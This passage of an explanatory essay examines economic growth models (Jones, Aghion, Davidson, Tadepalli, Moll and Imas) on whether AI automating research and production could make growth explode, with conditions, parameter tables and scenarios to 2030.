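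Suppose research then doubled every year. With 1 − φ at 3.1 and λ at 1, technology growth that started at 1 percent a year would pass 13 percent within five years and approach 22 percent. It would stay there only as long as research kept doubling. That depends on how fast output grows, because someone has to pay for the chips and electricity.

### When output pays for the researchers

The second condition takes this cost into account. Suppose capital, such as computers, robots and laboratories, does research with an exponent κ (kappa), while the number of human researchers stays constant:

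dA/dt = δ × K^κ × A^φ

Output is A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α), the population is constant, and people invest a fixed share of output. When technology improves, output rises and pays for more capital, which raises output again. In the long run, capital grows σ/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so K is proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(σκ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

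The exponent is positive, and growth explodes, if

σκ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Aghion and colleagues derive the same condition, writing β for κ. In their example, α, κ and φ all equal one-half, and growth explodes if σ exceeds one-half.

The derivation above is only a sketch, because capital may not keep up with technology once growth explodes. The published proof also contained an error, though correcting it did not change the condition. According to Jones's revision notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof in 2023, and in January 2026 Jones added a more elegant proof by the AI system ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

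If σ and κ are 1 and 1 − φ is 3.1, the condition holds only when 1 − α is below 0.32, so capital's share of income must be above about 0.68. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports a share of 0.42 for American private business in 2023, so the condition currently fails even if machines can do all research. The table shows how the result depends on φ and κ.

| 1 − φ | First condition, with λ = 1 | Capital share needed if κ = 1 | Capital share needed if κ = 0.5 |
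|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chip density) | holds | any | any |
| 1 | borderline | above 0 | above 0.50 |
| 2.5 (whole economy, faster wage growth) | fails | above 0.60 | above 0.80 |
| 3.1 (whole economy) | fails | above 0.68 | above 0.84 |

In these models α also measures the share of ordinary production that machines can do. If machines take over more tasks in factories and offices, α rises and the condition becomes easier to meet. When α reaches 1, the right-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any value of φ.

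Growth would then accelerate even if people still did all the research. With σ equal to 1, output would be proportional to capital, and its growth rate would be

growth of technology + investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, people invest a fifth of output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Investment then adds 8 percent to capital each year, so output grows by 1 + 8 − 5, or 4 percent. Seventy years later, technology has doubled and each machine produces twice as much, so growth is 1 + 16 − 5, or 12 percent. The growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output remains finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the literature, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

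### Why AI software may have a different φ

The value of 3.1 measures the average difficulty of raising productivity across the American economy. Progress in one field can be much easier, as the 0.2 for chip density shows, and the feedback might begin in AI software. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research that went into improving them, the returns are high enough for an explosion. When growth is steady, the ratio of the first growth rate to the second equals λ/(1 − φ), which is about 0.32 for the whole economy if 1 − φ is 3.1 and λ is 1.

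Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates this ratio at 1.07 for the efficiency of AI software, more than three times the figure for the whole economy and just above the threshold of 1. If λ is 1, this estimate implies that φ is near 0. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data fit both a rapid slowdown and a strong explosion.

Tadepalli argues that efficiency is not enough and that AI must also take over new research tasks quickly enough, because running a million copies of a program doesn't help with a task the program cannot do. The estimated return for taking over new tasks is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate comes from the "time horizon" measured by the nonprofit METR, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts.

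With compute and human labour fixed, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, since estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute needed to train new systems and run experiments. If that compute becomes the bottleneck, additional automated researchers will help much less.

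Duplicated work could also slow the process. With λ at 0.5, a thousand times as many automated researchers would make only about 32 times as many discoveries.

Ord objects instead to the blow-up, because a new AI system takes time to design, train and test. If this takes at least a month, an AI company can go through at most twelve generations a year, and capability stays finite at every date however much each generation improves. A blow-up would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without a blow-up. If dA/dt is A × log A, for example, the growth rate grows exponentially. The objection therefore weakens predictions that the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, but not the prediction that progress could become extremely fast.

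### The case for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti list several earlier papers, including Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in which AI could cause explosive growth by automating both production and research. In the second condition, automating research raises κ and automating production lowers 1 − α, and each change makes the other more effective.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to an economy with several research sectors. Better technology in one sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two effects outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere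 are automated.

Five percent is enough, even though the economy-wide condition requires a capital share of 68 percent, probably mainly because software research can explode by itself and then speed up other research. This effect can be weak. In the simplest way of combining tasks, software that does 5 percent of a sector's research enters with an exponent of 0.05, so making it a million times better only doubles the sector's research effort. An explosion in software overcomes this because the equations put no upper limit on how good software can become. If there is a limit, the effect on the rest of the economy could be modest.

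Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Economists who expect explosive growth and those who expect slower change disagree mainly about whether machines will take over tasks that quickly.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The two conditions assume that tasks can replace each other fairly easily, which is not true in many kinds of work. A hospital with unlimited diagnostic software still needs somebody to turn patients over in bed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, scarce tasks limit total output even when the supply of other tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce tasks weak links.

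They calculate what would happen if machines did a fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity. If these tasks now account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is e, output is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(e/(1−e))

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. For cognitive work in general, they assume one-third, or half of everything paid to labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Infinite productivity in software | Infinite productivity in all cognitive work |
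|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. The gains look tiny for infinite productivity partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If the people and resources now used for cognitive work moved to other tasks and were equally productive there, the 19 percent gain would become 78 percent. Even then, output would rise once, without a permanent increase in its growth rate.

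For the long run, they built a model in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Whether growth explodes depends on one number:

λ/(1 − φ) × [0.5 + m × s/(1 − s)]

Here s is capital's long-run share of income, and m is the percentage by which machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The 0.5 is the corresponding percentage for people. Growth explodes if the result exceeds 1. They set φ to −2 and λ to 1, and compare two futures.

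| | AI continues the pattern of private business | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| m | 4.13 | 9.96 |
| Result of the formula | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2.0% now, 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long run | approaches 19% a year | infinite before 2060 |

In the first case, income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the second case, growth explodes unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve.

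The first result is very close to 1, and it is unclear which side of 1 it falls on. The draft uses a long-run capital share of 0.36, but its formula for that share gives 0.41 with the parameters it prints. With 0.41, the result would be about 1.13 and growth would explode. This hardly matters in practice, because the explosion would take more than three centuries by the draft's rule of thumb. The draft's case for slow change therefore depends much more on how fast machines improve and take over tasks than on whether growth eventually explodes.

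The evidence on speed is thin. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how far each of a long list of tasks had been automated in different years, a method they call "heroic". By this measure, machines in private business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap falls to 0.1 points.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that Jones and Tonetti's paper does not consider early enough automation. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and puts growth in the paper's fastest scenario at 13 percent by then, which is higher than in the March draft. Both sides agree that tasks only people can do limit growth, but they disagree about how long such tasks will exist.

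Growth could accelerate more slowly if machines took over research gradually. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing research force. If φ is above 0, growth settles at a steady rate even with a constant population. With an elasticity of 0.5 and φ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year would keep technology growing by 4 percent a year. But if φ is as low as −2.1, machines become the scarce input and growth fades.

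Automation may also not make discovery any easier. People need years of study to reach the frontier of a field, and AI could remove that problem by absorbing far more knowledge than a person. But if new ideas are hard to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, they will be hard for machines to find too. Aghion and colleagues add that physical laws limit some processes, such as power generation, however intelligent the researcher is.

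### Growth over the next decade

In September 2026, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they do not call it a forecast. They accept that AI capabilities are already exploding and that standard growth models allow growth of any speed, but they doubt that these capabilities will raise growth that much so soon.

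They list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to personal services or scarce goods. There must be buyers for the additional output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and automated research must make technology grow explosively.

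They also recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, which would already be remarkable. Growth of 16.6 percent multiplies it by 10 in 15 years and by 100 in 30. This is a useful check on intuition, but it cannot show that such growth is impossible, because a person in 1700 would have found the income levels of 2000 just as implausible.

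Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12 percent, so the bet is safer than their main claim.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three possible paths to 2030. They stress that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also write that the views are their own, though the paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is the research institute of an AI company with a stake in the subject.

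| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | – | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

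The last row shows that faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. GDP is 32 percent higher, and research spending rises with it. But with λ/(1 − φ) at 0.35, the extra spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 10 percent, and most of that increase takes decades. Growth of 15 percent comes from firms handing existing tasks to AI very quickly, and this source of growth runs out once they have handed over all the tasks AI can do.

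The extreme scenario contradicts the last of Moll and Imas's five assumptions, because double-digit growth for a year or two does not require explosive technology. It also falls short of the second condition, because capital receives only 55 percent of income in 2030. This second comparison is rough, since tasks in this model replace each other less easily than the condition assumes.

Anton Korinek also co-wrote the paper with Davidson in which the economy explodes within six years. The results differ so much largely because the models include different things. In the scenarios, new ideas do not lead to more automation, AI affects only cognitive work, and the analysis stops at 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce an explosion and probably underestimates the effect on research.

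*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, found that experts' growth forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Further progress in AI may therefore do little to settle the disagreement until it affects output.

### How far machines already do research

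AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Ord's examples include designing a faster way to multiply matrices, helping to write the code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. Tadepalli notes that the leading companies say AI has sped up their research, but each publishes different statistics, and there is no agreed measure of how much of the work is automated.

The time horizon is the closest thing to a common measure. Tadepalli, using METR's data, reports that it doubled every four to seven months, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. AI can do longer and longer tasks, mostly in software, but a project can still depend on a few tasks that AI does badly, so the time horizon doesn't measure what fraction of research people could now leave to machines.

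The growth figures do not yet show an acceleration. According to Korinek and colleagues, AI has had fairly small effects on the labour market even though people are using it much more. Only 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, although they employed 32 percent of workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. But annual growth often differs from its average by a percentage point or two, so a single good year could easily be due to chance.

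Even if the extreme scenario were correct, the figures so far would provide little evidence of it, because in all three scenarios almost all of the difference in growth appears after 2027.

### Do earlier failed predictions count against this one?

Predictions of accelerating growth have a poor record. Von Foerster's formula predicted that population would become infinite in November 2026, a date that has now passed. Hanson's fitted curve predicted much faster growth after 2000 than occurred, and Romer's equation implied that postwar American growth should have risen fivefold.

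These predictions failed for reasons that do not apply directly to machines. Population stopped accelerating because people chose to have fewer children, but firms have no similar reason to stop buying useful machines as they get richer. Romer's equation failed because it set φ to 1, which the new argument does not require. The evidence against Romer's equation is already part of the new argument, because it is why economists now estimate 1 − φ at around 3 and why the first condition fails for the whole economy. Treating the equation's failure as a separate reason for doubt would partly count the same evidence twice.

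The failures of earlier models are a better reason to distrust precise dates. In each case, somebody fitted an equation to past growth and left out something that later became important. Simulations that end in a blow-up within six years, or before 2060, could easily have the same fault.

Computers are a closer precedent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks what people in 1970 would have predicted if they had known that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper. Many would have expected most workers to become obsolete, yet the American economy kept growing by about 2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, but growth did not accelerate.

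This counts strongly against the view that spectacular progress in some tasks must speed up the whole economy. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly everything, because in the past the tasks that still needed people held growth back. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones expects weak links to slow any acceleration but still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will cause one. No earlier episode tests that possibility, because people have so far remained essential to both production and research.
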